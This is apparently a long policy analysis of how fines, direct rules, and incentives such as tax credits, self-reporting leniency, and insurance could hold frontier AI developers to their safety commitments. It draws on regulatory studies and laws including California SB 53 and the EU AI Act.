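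A rival that skips the test can also take customers from a company that runs it, which can raise C far more than the testers' fees do. In the table, the fine stays at 3% of turnover and only the rival's behavior changes. The $20 million is an assumed cost of delay, which is low because customers have nowhere else to go.

| The rival's conduct | Cost of keeping the promise | Break-even chance of a fine |
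|---|---|---|
| It delays its own model too. | $20 million | 1% |
| It releases at once and takes 2% of the company's revenue for four weeks. | $100 million | 5% |
| It releases at once and keeps those customers for a year. | $1.3 billion | 67% |

A penalty that looks overwhelming in the first two cases may fail in the last. In a small industry, a scandal at one developer can hurt the rest, so their shared reputation may restrain a rival. But each company still has to guess what the others will do.

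### Do managers behave this way?

Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), tested the theory on Australian nursing homes. After scandals over neglected residents, the federal government had introduced 31 standards of care in 1987. The researchers interviewed the heads of 410 homes between May 1988 and March 1990. They chose a setting in which the theory ought to do well, because the average home had only about forty employees and the single director who weighed the risks also controlled most of what happened.

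Each director estimated the chance that the authorities would find out if a home continually failed six standards. The directors then estimated the chance of each of five penalties if the home had not fixed the problem within a year, and rated how severe each would be. The penalties ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. Multiplying these answers gave each director's own estimate of p × L. The researchers compared this estimate with how well the home met the 31 standards, as rated by government inspectors and by the directors themselves.

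The researchers found practically no relationship between the total expected penalty and compliance. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was −0.01 using the inspectors' ratings and 0.02 using the directors'. Directors who thought their state government was likely to detect breaches ran slightly more compliant homes, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.09, but this link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put all the penalties into one model.

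Braithwaite and Makkai then looked for groups that the theory might fit better. They separately tested directors who owned the homes they ran, profit-making homes, directors who had thought about penalties, unemotional directors and directors who did not believe in the standards. The theory did not fit any of these groups much better. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, tested the theory again with panel data, which follow the same subjects over time, and found that it still lacked general explanatory power.

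The 1991 study has one serious gap, its lack of good figures for C. The researchers asked directors what it would cost to meet the standards they were failing, and many of the answers were wild guesses. Expected penalties still explained very little when the researchers grouped the standards into cheap, medium and expensive ones, but the poor data make this a weak test. The directors also had not yet seen any formal penalty under the new standards. On average they put the chance of federal detection at 76%, which the researchers considered unrealistically high.

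An AI developer may calculate more carefully than a nursing home, since it employs lawyers and finance staff and has far more money at stake. But it also has many more layers of management. Braithwaite and Makkai warn that top managers in larger organisations often do not know about decisions to break the law, because middle managers make them. The person who shortens the testers' schedule may never think about a fine that would worry the chief executive.

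### Punishing one company to warn the others

Becker's theory also depends on companies knowing roughly what happens to those that get caught. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) tested whether they do. They picked eight serious pollution cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries, generally in the same state as the offender.

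Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. 89% could recall at least one fine against some other company, but their knowledge was vague. The median respondent could think of eight fines in the country over the previous year or two, although thirty-one companies had paid fines in Louisiana alone in a single year. Among those who guessed the size of the fine in the case described to them, 68% guessed about ten times too low.

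Yet 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most of the action was modest. While 57% of facilities had reviewed their environmental programmes, 32% had installed new equipment. The companies reported this themselves, and the question covered anything they had ever done, so the 63% doesn't measure the effect of any one case. The researchers estimate that 10% to 20% of facilities responded to the case from their own industry.

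A calculating company would act because the news made punishment seem more likely or more severe. The survey does not support this explanation, since managers who saw a higher risk of detection and fines were no more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues suggest that most of the companies already intended to comply. News of a penalty reminded them to check that their procedures were working, and reassured them that competitors who cheated would not get away with it. This reassurance matters for AI because a developer that pays for outside testing has good reason to wonder whether its rivals are doing the same.

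The researchers add that American environmental enforcement was more than twenty-five years old by then, and that penalties may matter more in a young system. AI safety law is young, so companies may learn from its first few penalties whether anyone will enforce the rules at all.

Unlike those two studies, *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, by Wayne Gray and John Scholz, measured harm directly, using injury records and safety inspections from 6,842 American manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985. Gray and Scholz estimated that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. Enforcement therefore seems to work, but not quite as Becker's formula implies. The chance of a penalty and its size had unequal effects, and a plant's own experience of inspection mattered as well as the general risk for plants like it. They concluded that a behavioural model fitted the results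 better than one in which firms respond to the expected penalty.

### Where the calculation is still useful

Managers' poor knowledge of fines does not refute Becker, because he did not assume that people have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly. The nursing-home results count more against his theory, because the directors' own beliefs about penalties failed to predict their conduct. A government should not expect that raising a fine from, say, $150 million to $200 million will increase compliance by a predictable amount.

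Neither the nursing-home study nor the pollution survey tested what happens when breaking a promise saves a company a hundred times the fine. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a research review, found some evidence that fines work, but only when they were very high and only in the short term. It also found that regulators' penalties had very inconsistent effects on corporations. This evidence suggests that the $1 million fine in the example is unlikely to achieve much by itself, and that the fine of 3% of turnover could work, but might not.

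The formula is most useful for finding the break-even chance of a fine and comparing it with the actual chance. If fining 5% of breaches would be enough to make compliance worthwhile, and outsiders can see most breaches, the company has a clear financial reason to keep its promise. If the figure is 67% and the test takes place entirely inside the company, anyone relying on the promise is depending on the managers' sense of duty. The calculation needs repeating whenever a rival releases a major model, because C is most likely to jump then.

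The calculation also helps explain why companies openly abandon promises, an option Becker's offenders did not have under the criminal law. Google and Anthropic both pointed to competition when they withdrew the pledges described earlier. A company that has made a voluntary promise can compare the cost of keeping it with the cost of withdrawing it and the expected cost of breaking it. Suppose that withdrawing the promise of outside testing would cost the imaginary company $40 million in goodwill. Withdrawal would then be cheaper than accepting a $100 million delay or secretly skipping the test and facing an expected fine of $975 million. Raising the penalty for broken promises would not change the company's choice to withdraw. The government would have to make withdrawal more expensive or turn the promise into a duty that the company cannot withdraw from.

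## Securing commitments with direct rules

A company that has only promised outside testing can withdraw the promise when a rival gets ahead. A direct rule takes that choice away. Lawmakers writing one have to decide whether to require a particular measure, a particular outcome, or a process by which the company manages the risk itself.

### Which type of rule to use

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, assume that finding out how to reduce the harm a company causes usually costs the company less than it would cost the government. But the company has too little reason to spend the money or to share what it learns. Two facts about an industry largely determine which type of rule will work.

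The choice of rule depends on how easily the government can measure the harm and how much companies differ from each other and from one year to the next. If the government can measure the harm at a reasonable cost, it can require an outcome and let each company find the cheapest way to reach it. If companies all work in much the same way and their methods are stable, it can prescribe a specific safety measure, because one good solution will suit everyone. The case for a management-based rule is strongest when harm is hard to measure and companies vary.

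In food safety, for example, inspectors cannot see or smell bacteria in meat, and meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive. Plants also differ too much for a single set of instructions. In the late 1990s, American regulators therefore began requiring each plant to identify its own hazards, set limits at the points where it could control them, and keep records that inspectors could read.

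Frontier AI is a mixed case. The leading developers build similar models, which makes them more alike than food plants, but their methods change within months. The best rule also depends on the commitment:

| Commitment | Can the government measure the result? | Are methods similar and stable? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Poorly, because disasters are rare and tests are immature | Similar, but not stable | A required process, with a few prescribed minimums such as the time outsiders get |
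| Protecting model weights | Partly, because a theft may go unnoticed but friendly attackers can try the defences | Yes for basics such as access control, less so for defences against states | Prescribed basics, plus a required result in a simulated attack |
| Reporting incidents | Yes, once someone outside learns of the incident | Yes | A prescribed deadline, recipient and list of contents |

Other industries show the same pattern for security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. Payment-card companies handle similar data in similar ways, and their industry's standard prescribes detailed measures, though a company may use a different measure if it shows that the substitute meets the same objective. Chemical plants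 differ more, so their regulator set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft, and let each plant decide how to meet them. For high-risk AI developers, the researchers sketch a combination of prescribed measures and performance standards, with inspections and attempts by government specialists to break in. They had too little public data on security to conclude which approach protects best.

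It is easy to set a deadline for reporting incidents, but harder to define which incidents must be reported. If a model behaves oddly during a test, its developer and a regulator may disagree in good faith about whether that counts as an incident.

### Requiring a plan and requiring the company to follow it

A management-based rule can require a company to make a plan, to carry it out, or both. Coglianese and Lazer work out which is needed by comparing three amounts:

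- C<sub>p</sub> is the cost of making the plan.
- E(M) is what the company expects, before planning, to gain from carrying it out.
- M is what it actually stands to gain, which it learns only by planning.

| | Carrying out the plan pays (M > 0) | Carrying out the plan loses money (M < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning looks worthwhile (E(M) > C<sub>p</sub>)** | No rule needed | Require the company to follow its plan |
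| **Planning looks like a waste (E(M) < C<sub>p</sub>)** | Require a plan | Require both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals shows that a duty to plan can be enough. It required factories to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to adopt any, and in one survey about 80% of them reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had found. Many of these projects presumably saved money. Holding back a finished AI model saves no money, so a commitment to do that probably needs both a duty to plan and a duty to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think that needing both duties is the most common case.

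A duty to follow the plan has a side effect, which their own figures illustrate. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the company $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000, and the company will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a change that helps only the public and costs the company $2 million, and that the regulator would insist on it. The expected gain becomes

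(10% × $1 million) − (10% × $2 million) = −$100,000

and the company does better not to look. For an AI developer, looking means testing for dangerous abilities. A law that obliges it to act on whatever it finds, but leaves the thoroughness of the search to the company, gives it a reason to search less carefully. If it does find something expensive, it also has a reason to hide it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to carry out plans needs planning requirements alongside it, if only to let the regulator see how the company reached its conclusions.

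### What fines, inspections and planning laws achieved

The best evidence on direct rules comes from ordinary workplaces and factories. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, tested an outcome rule, a permit limit on how much pollution a mill could discharge. They followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills, comparing the mills' own monthly discharge reports for 1990 to 1996 with the fines and orders that 23 regulatory authorities had issued.

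In the year after a regulator imposed an additional fine on a mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the one fined. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect. The size of the fine mattered far less than whether there was one, since a fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about 1%.

These results are more encouraging than the surveys described earlier, in which managers knew little about fines elsewhere. But some of the effect may come from things the analysis did not count, such as extra warning calls to other mills after a regulator fines one. Only slightly over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month to begin with, so a fall of two-thirds means roughly one fewer offender per hundred mills. Mills could also avoid many violations through maintenance and attention, which is a small sacrifice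 compared with losing a month's lead over a rival.

Another worry is that the mills reported their own data, and a mill that fears a fine might lie. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present and found no sign that they did. Employees who falsified reports also risked prison. AI developers' reports about their own tests currently have no comparable check.

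In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) measured the effects of workplace safety inspections. California officials had randomly chosen some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar uninspected firms, using records from 1996 to 2006. Inspected firms had 9.5% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no effect on sales, jobs or the firms' survival. They did not separate the effects of rules that prescribe equipment, rules that require outcomes and rules that require plans.

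The study's design was slightly less randomized than its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which officials had drawn the firms, so they constructed the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor reviewed the paper and rated its evidence as moderate for this reason, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The lack of economic damage is relevant to AI, where opponents of regulation often predict that it will slow companies down, but the comparison is limited because a safety inspection rarely stops a factory from selling its product for a month.

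The closest parallel to the new AI laws that has been studied is a type of management-based rule, the pollution-planning laws that 14 states adopted in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared roughly 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. Factories under the laws reduced their toxic releases more than the rest and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Factories could not choose whether the law covered them, so the selection effect is a smaller problem here than in studies of voluntary programmes, but the states that passed the laws may already have been improving faster. Massachusetts credits its law with part of a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that emissions also fell unusually fast in other New England states without comparable programmes.

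Measured pollution releases can also mislead. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar pollution plans, notes that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. An AI law could affect incident reports in the same way. If reported incidents rise in the law's first year, the models may have become more dangerous, or companies may just be reporting incidents they previously kept private.

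All three studies measured frequent events, namely injuries and discharges. Nobody can count AI catastrophes this way, and half a dozen developers are too few for such a comparison. The studies support the view that enforcement changes conduct and that even planning laws can reduce harm, but they cannot show how much an AI law would reduce the chance of a disaster.

### Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

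Electricity offers a precedent for turning voluntary standards into law. Mitch and colleagues describe how an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Council, ran a voluntary scheme for years that some members did not fully follow. The council itself asked for legal powers. In 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout, Congress passed a law that allowed the council to penalise companies that broke the standards. The industry continued to write the standards, and the federal government approved and enforced them.

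American states have done something similar for AI, but each developer writes its own standard. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers can leave difficult subjects out of a voluntary framework, but the statute lists subjects that the framework must cover. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, these include the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The requirement to cover internal use addresses the gap, noted earlier, in promises to test only before public release.

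The law covers only catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's summary, the law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A developer that broke a promise about election misinformation would not normally breach this part of the law.

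New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 likewise require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and Illinois also requires outside testing. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack, whatever they promised in their own frameworks. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for them to show that they comply.

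| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
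| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the earlier example of a four-week delay, the company saved $100 million by skipping the test. For California's maximum fine to match that saving, a court would have to find 100 separate violations, or 200 if the company had an even chance of escaping a penalty. The European maximum is high enough to affect the company's decision, provided that the Commission is willing to impose it. Shimshack and Ward's findings on mills suggest that California's smaller fine could still deter developers, since a first penalty would show all of them that the attorney general reads the frameworks.

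A breach can be as mundane as failing to publish or update a framework, an example given in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a guide by another law firm, Steptoe. A more serious breach might resemble xAI's release of Grok 4 without the promised test results, which happened before SB 53 was in force. A large developer that did the same in 2026 would risk a penalty.

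California's official statistics will be of limited use for finding out which companies comply. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on safety incidents, and the attorney general must report on what employees have disclosed. But the law firm ZwillGen explains that both reports will contain only anonymised and combined information. For example, an outsider could learn that developers reported nine incidents, but not that one developer reported none. Scoring individual companies will still depend on court filings, the companies' publications and people who have seen the conduct.

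Much also depends on decisions that California has yet to make. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says these include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by importance. It supports the general design, in which companies choose their safety practices and the state verifies their claims, but says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

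### Punishing a false promise

Deception law can reach a company that no safety statute covers. The FTC can most easily act against false claims about past testing. A broken promise about future testing is harder to punish, because the company may have meant it at the time and changed its mind when a competitor released something better.

The FTC can still win cases over broken promises, but slowly, as its privacy case against Facebook shows. It accused Facebook of failing to keep promises about users' data, and in 2012 it finalised a settlement that ordered the company to change its practices but did not fine it. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties for breaking an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order. An AI company might therefore pay nothing the first time it broke a safety promise, then face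 a very large penalty the second time. The seven years between Facebook's settlement and its penalty would be a long delay in an industry that releases new models every few months.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California does not have to show that a customer would have bought a different chatbot, which is a difficulty for the FTC. A company has a defence if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also means the attorney general may need internal documents to prove what the company knew.

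The FTC, which was investigating several AI companies by the autumn of 2026, may be the first to obtain such documents. It can compel companies to hand over records, including test schedules and messages about release dates, which people who score safety commitments from public documents have not been able to see. An investigation is not an accusation and can end without a case, but if the FTC published its findings, they could still help establish which promises companies had kept.

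### Rules that age and rules that few people enforce

A common objection to direct rules is that technology will overtake them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues for mandated transparency on the grounds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The chemical industry's experience suggests that less prescriptive rules can have the same problem. Its security standards prescribed outcomes and left the methods to each plant, yet the Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without reviewing or updating the cybersecurity guidance, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and the government could no longer enforce the standards.

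Lawmakers can put a general duty in the statute and the details in guidance, which officials can change more quickly. This only helps if someone is responsible for updating the guidance. SB 53 gives part of that responsibility to the companies, which must review their frameworks at least once a year. The companies know the technology best but benefit from less demanding wording, so a regulator needs to read the revisions.

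Enforcement can fall behind even when the rule is up to date. In health care, the federal office that enforces data-security rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60 investigators, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. In the payment-card industry, where outside firms scan companies' systems for weaknesses, researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws and that companies received certificates anyway. Mitch and colleagues conclude from cases like these that a regime needs legal authority, expertise and enough staff, and that a serious lack of any one weakens the others.

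### Compliance on paper

Food regulators found that many companies had the required plans but not good ones. When the Department of Agriculture closely examined 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations of the planning rules at 44. Of these, 42 had an incomplete analysis of the hazards, on which the rest of the plan depends. Government inspectors were continuously present at the plants, but their skills suited the old method of looking at and smelling carcasses, so they could check whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan made sense.

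Fish processors had the opposite problem. The Food and Drug Administration visited them only once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could check only the company's paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

Yet the food became safer after the meat rules began. The share of samples containing salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer also report that illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria tracked by the government fell 23% between 1996 and 2001. Neither figure has a comparison group, and other improvements may have contributed. Still, the declines are a reason not to judge a rule only by how many companies comply perfectly. Even a poor hazard analysis may be better than none, because someone at the plant had to think about the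 hazards.

An AI regulator would make the same mistake as the meat inspectors if it checked only that a company had a framework with the required sections filled in. It needs people who can ask why a company tested for one kind of cyberattack and not another, and access to records that the company did not write for publication. Employees also need protection, since they may be the only people who know that a record is false. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who report safety risks or breaches of the law.

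Approving plans in advance would catch bad ones earlier. Canada does this for fish processors, while the United States relies on later inspections, apparently because the American agency has fewer resources per plant. Approval would be more practical with a handful of AI developers. But it would delay each important change, including changes that make a framework safer, and an agency that had approved a bad plan might be reluctant to criticise it later.

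### Weaker frameworks

A law that holds companies to their own commitments gives them a reason to word those commitments carefully. Suppose one developer writes that it will pause if its safeguards fall behind, and another writes that it may consider pausing. If their safeguards fall behind and neither pauses, only the first has clearly broken its framework. SB 53 punishes a company for departing from its framework, but the company can change the text as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, which shows that a revision can remove even a prominent commitment. A developer could also write a modest framework to satisfy the statute and keep its more ambitious policy separate and voluntary.

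Legislators can respond by requiring more specific content. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required only a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find improvements, which gives an inspector little to check. A federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a plant's written instructions must address, including start-up, emergency shutdown and the consequences of departing from normal operation. An AI law could similarly require each framework to state the test result at which the company would stop, who decides, and how much time outside testers get, while still letting the company choose the threshold.

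Requiring too much detail would bring back the weaknesses of a prescribed measure, so a regulator should probably require it only where vague wording makes a promise impossible to break. Europe's separate duty to reduce systemic risk is another safeguard, because a company cannot escape it by writing a weaker framework. But the Commission has to show what adequate reduction would have been, and the developer usually has better evidence about that.

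Outsiders can check whether the new laws have weakened companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Applying their 65 criteria to the versions published since then would show which passages became vaguer. Commitments to pause or to withhold a model are worth checking first, because companies have the most to lose if they are held to them.

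## Securing commitments with incentives

A law that holds developers to their own frameworks gives them no reason to promise more than the law requires. Incentives can give them a reason, and may also be easier to pass into law. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that American politicians who oppose mandates might accept tax credits and contract preferences, because these restrict nobody.

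Each incentive needs someone to pay for it and evidence to trigger it. Each also gives companies a way to collect the reward without doing the safety work.

| Incentive | Who pays | What triggers it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | Audited records of safety spending | Relabel ordinary research as safety research |
| Public contract | Taxpayers, if fewer companies bid | A test report or certificate | Certify the version it sells to the government and neglect the others |
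| Lower penalty for self-reporting | The public, which gives up part of a fine | Prompt disclosure by the company | Report small breaches and hide large ones |
| Easier proof of compliance | The regulator, which gives up some scrutiny | Signing and following an approved code | Sign, then follow the loosest reading of the code |
| Liability | The company, or its victims if it cannot pay | Harm, plus proof of carelessness | Avoid written promises that a court could use |
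| Insurance price | The company, through its premium | The insurer's assessment | Conceal bad test results when buying cover |
| Publicity | The company that gets the bad press | An official finding or a ranking | Improve only what the ranking counts |

### Counting what an incentive buys

Suppose a government offers ten AI developers $5 million each to have outsiders test every major model. Eight accept and do the testing. The government could announce that it had bought eight compliant companies for $5 million apiece. But if six of the eight would have done the testing anyway, the money changed the conduct of only two:

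(8 × $5 million) ÷ (8 − 6) = $20 million per additional complier

| Of the eight, companies that would have complied anyway | Additional compliers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | $5 million |
| 4 | 4 | $10 million |
| 6 | 2 | $20 million |
| 7 | 1 | $40 million |

The government knows how many companies took the money, but it has to estimate how many would have complied without it. That estimate should usually be high because of the selection effect. The offer appeals most to companies for which testing is cheap, and those companies are also the most likely to test without being paid. A $5 million payment will not persuade a developer that expects a test to cost it $100 million in delayed sales.

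The $20 million could still be worth paying, since a single dangerous release could do far more damage than that, but the calculation should count only the companies that comply because of the incentive. The same is true of incentives that involve no cash. If a regulator rewards eight companies with fewer inspections, it will miss more breaches across all eight, while only two of them comply because of the reward.

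### Tax credits and public contracts

Arbel, a law professor, proposes a tax credit for research on AI safety. His model is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the Act's tax credit led them to direct additional spending to this research. He thinks AI developers also have money but need an incentive to spend it on safety. He says OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team 1% to 2%.

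A credit on all safety spending would mostly pay for work already under way. If a developer spends $100 million a year on safety and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million, taxpayers pay $22 million for $10 million of additional work. A credit on the increase alone would cost $2 million and still return 20 cents on each extra dollar. But a company expecting such a credit has a reason to spend little in the year that sets its baseline.

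Relabelling is harder to prevent. Arbel concedes that safety research is difficult to separate from research that makes models more capable, and he and a co-author have designed audits to deal with this. He also argues that companies would be irrational to build elaborate schemes around modest subsidies, but relabelling doesn't require an elaborate scheme. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales, so an accountant could honestly record it as either safety research or product development. A credit limited to outside testers' fees would be easier to check and closer to what companies have promised.

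Arbel would also give customers a credit, perhaps 10% of what they pay, for using AI services with a safety certificate. This could influence foreign developers that want American customers, but it could also become expensive. If every customer of the $65 billion company in the earlier example qualified, the credit would cost taxpayers $6.5 billion a year. The certifier would also face heavy pressure to approve products, and Arbel accepts that nobody yet has comprehensive criteria for a safe model.

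Governments can use public contracts to reward safety commitments without a new subsidy. Under Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter", developers that lead on safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. But a contract has to be large to make up for a delay. A $200 million contract with a 30% profit margin earns the developer $60 million, which is less than the $100 million it would lose by waiting four weeks for the testers. Requiring safety tests for a contract also works only if officials will turn down a better model that hasn't had them.

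### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. The company has to find the violation before a regulator would have, report it within 21 days and usually correct it within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003.

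Most of the violations companies reported were minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement, and the self-reported ones more often concerned failures in reporting. Companies may have hidden their serious violations, or the policy may have excluded them.

Small disclosures can still be informative if the companies that make them are unusually careful. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, concluded that such companies often are. In a 2008 working version of the study, they matched 688 facilities that had reported themselves with about 19,300 that had not, using only matches in the same industry with the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement in the previous two years.

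| Change after self-reporting, relative to matched facilities | Accidental toxic releases | Air-pollution inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | −20% | −17% |
| Facilities with a clean recent record | −23% | −23% |
| Facilities with recent violations | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Regulators therefore inspected the facilities that had improved less often and kept inspecting the others as before. The matching makes the comparison much fairer, but it cannot rule out that a new, more careful manager both reported the violation and prevented the accidents. The facilities also supplied their own figures on accidental releases.

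A company has little reason to confess to something that nobody would otherwise discover. In an earlier draft of *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) reviewed research showing that facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution, although not every study found this. The reduction in the fine also has to be large enough to matter to the company. Halving California's maximum fine for an AI developer would save a company with $65 billion in turnover $500,000, whereas halving a European fine of 3% of turnover would save it $975 million. A self-reporting policy would therefore probably attract more reports in Europe.

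### Fewer inspections for members

In 2000, the EPA also began Performance Track, a programme that offered member companies public recognition and a lower priority for routine inspections in return for promises to go beyond what the law required. The agency said the programme attracted top environmental performers.

Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied the EPA's Performance Track programme through case studies, interviews and a national survey of manufacturing plants. In *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), they reported that members were distinguished from other plants by their willingness to engage with government agencies and community groups, but not by their environmental performance. The EPA, which had given members regulatory relief, closed the programme in 2009.

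Toffel and Short offer an explanation of why self-reporting identified careful companies better than membership did. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones have too much to lose by sending it. Joining a programme requires little of a company, while telling a regulator that it broke the law invites the regulator to look at everything else it does.

### The European code of practice

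Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also adds little burden, because the AI Act binds a developer whether or not it signs. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories get a ready way to show compliance, and the Commission promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty. A developer that refuses has to prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

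By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine developers took effect, making the relief for signatories more valuable.

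The list of signatories is poor evidence of what the code achieved, because most of the large developers on it had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the Act would have bound them anyway. The code's effect is the testing they do beyond what they would have done under the Act alone. Too few large developers are outside the code to measure this by comparing them with signatories, so an evaluator would have to compare dated test plans from before and after each company signed.

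The American evidence suggests that the Commission should not relax its scrutiny of a company merely for signing. It could start every signatory at the normal level of scrutiny, then ask for less information once outside checks have matched the company's own reports for a year or two. A company that discloses a failure before anyone else finds it would have a better claim to leniency than one that has only signed.

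### Negligence claims and insurance

A published commitment can also affect court cases, because common industry practice helps to define reasonable care. Wildeford summarises an argument by three legal researchers that negligence law already covers some AI harms. Their examples include a carelessly developed system that creates a damaging computer worm, and a developer that fails to take reasonable precautions against misuse.

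Suppose a developer promises outside testing of a model, and someone later uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. If the developer kept its promise, its lawyers can present the testers' report as evidence of care. If it skipped the testing, the hospital's lawyers can use the promise to show that the developer knew about the risk and a practical way to reduce it.

Like deception law, this gives companies a reason to promise less, and developers might even try to lower the legal standard by all promising little. Courts need not accept the lower standard. In the *T. J. Hooper* case in 1932, an American appeals court held that tugs without working radios were unseaworthy, although most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new precautions. A legislature could also protect developers that make specific promises and keep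 them, for example by having courts presume that they took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. The protection should depend on proof that the promised tests took place, because a presumption based on the promise alone would reward cosmetic compliance.

Insurance can turn a company's lawsuit risk into an annual premium. Suppose an untested model has a 3% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, and testing reduces this to 2%. The insurer's expected payments fall from $30 million to $20 million a year, so it can offer an annual discount of up to $10 million. That would cover what many testers charge, but not a delay that costs $100 million.

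Most policies also have a limit. If this one pays out at most $500 million, testing saves the insurer only $5 million. Others bear any loss above the limit, which is where the worst AI disasters would fall, so the discount does not reflect it. The insurer also has to know that the figures are 3% and 2%, and it has few past claims to estimate them from. Insurers of American nuclear plants do base premiums on safety ratings, but companies in that industry have unusually close ties. For AI, an insurer might do more good by refusing to cover a developer that will not show it the test results.

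### Publicity

Publicity is the cheapest incentive for a government to offer, and the EPA's 33/50 programme relied on it almost entirely. In 1991 the agency began writing to the chief executives of large polluters, asking for voluntary cuts in 17 toxic chemicals. The national goals were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. The agency eventually invited about 8,000 companies, and roughly 1,300 joined.

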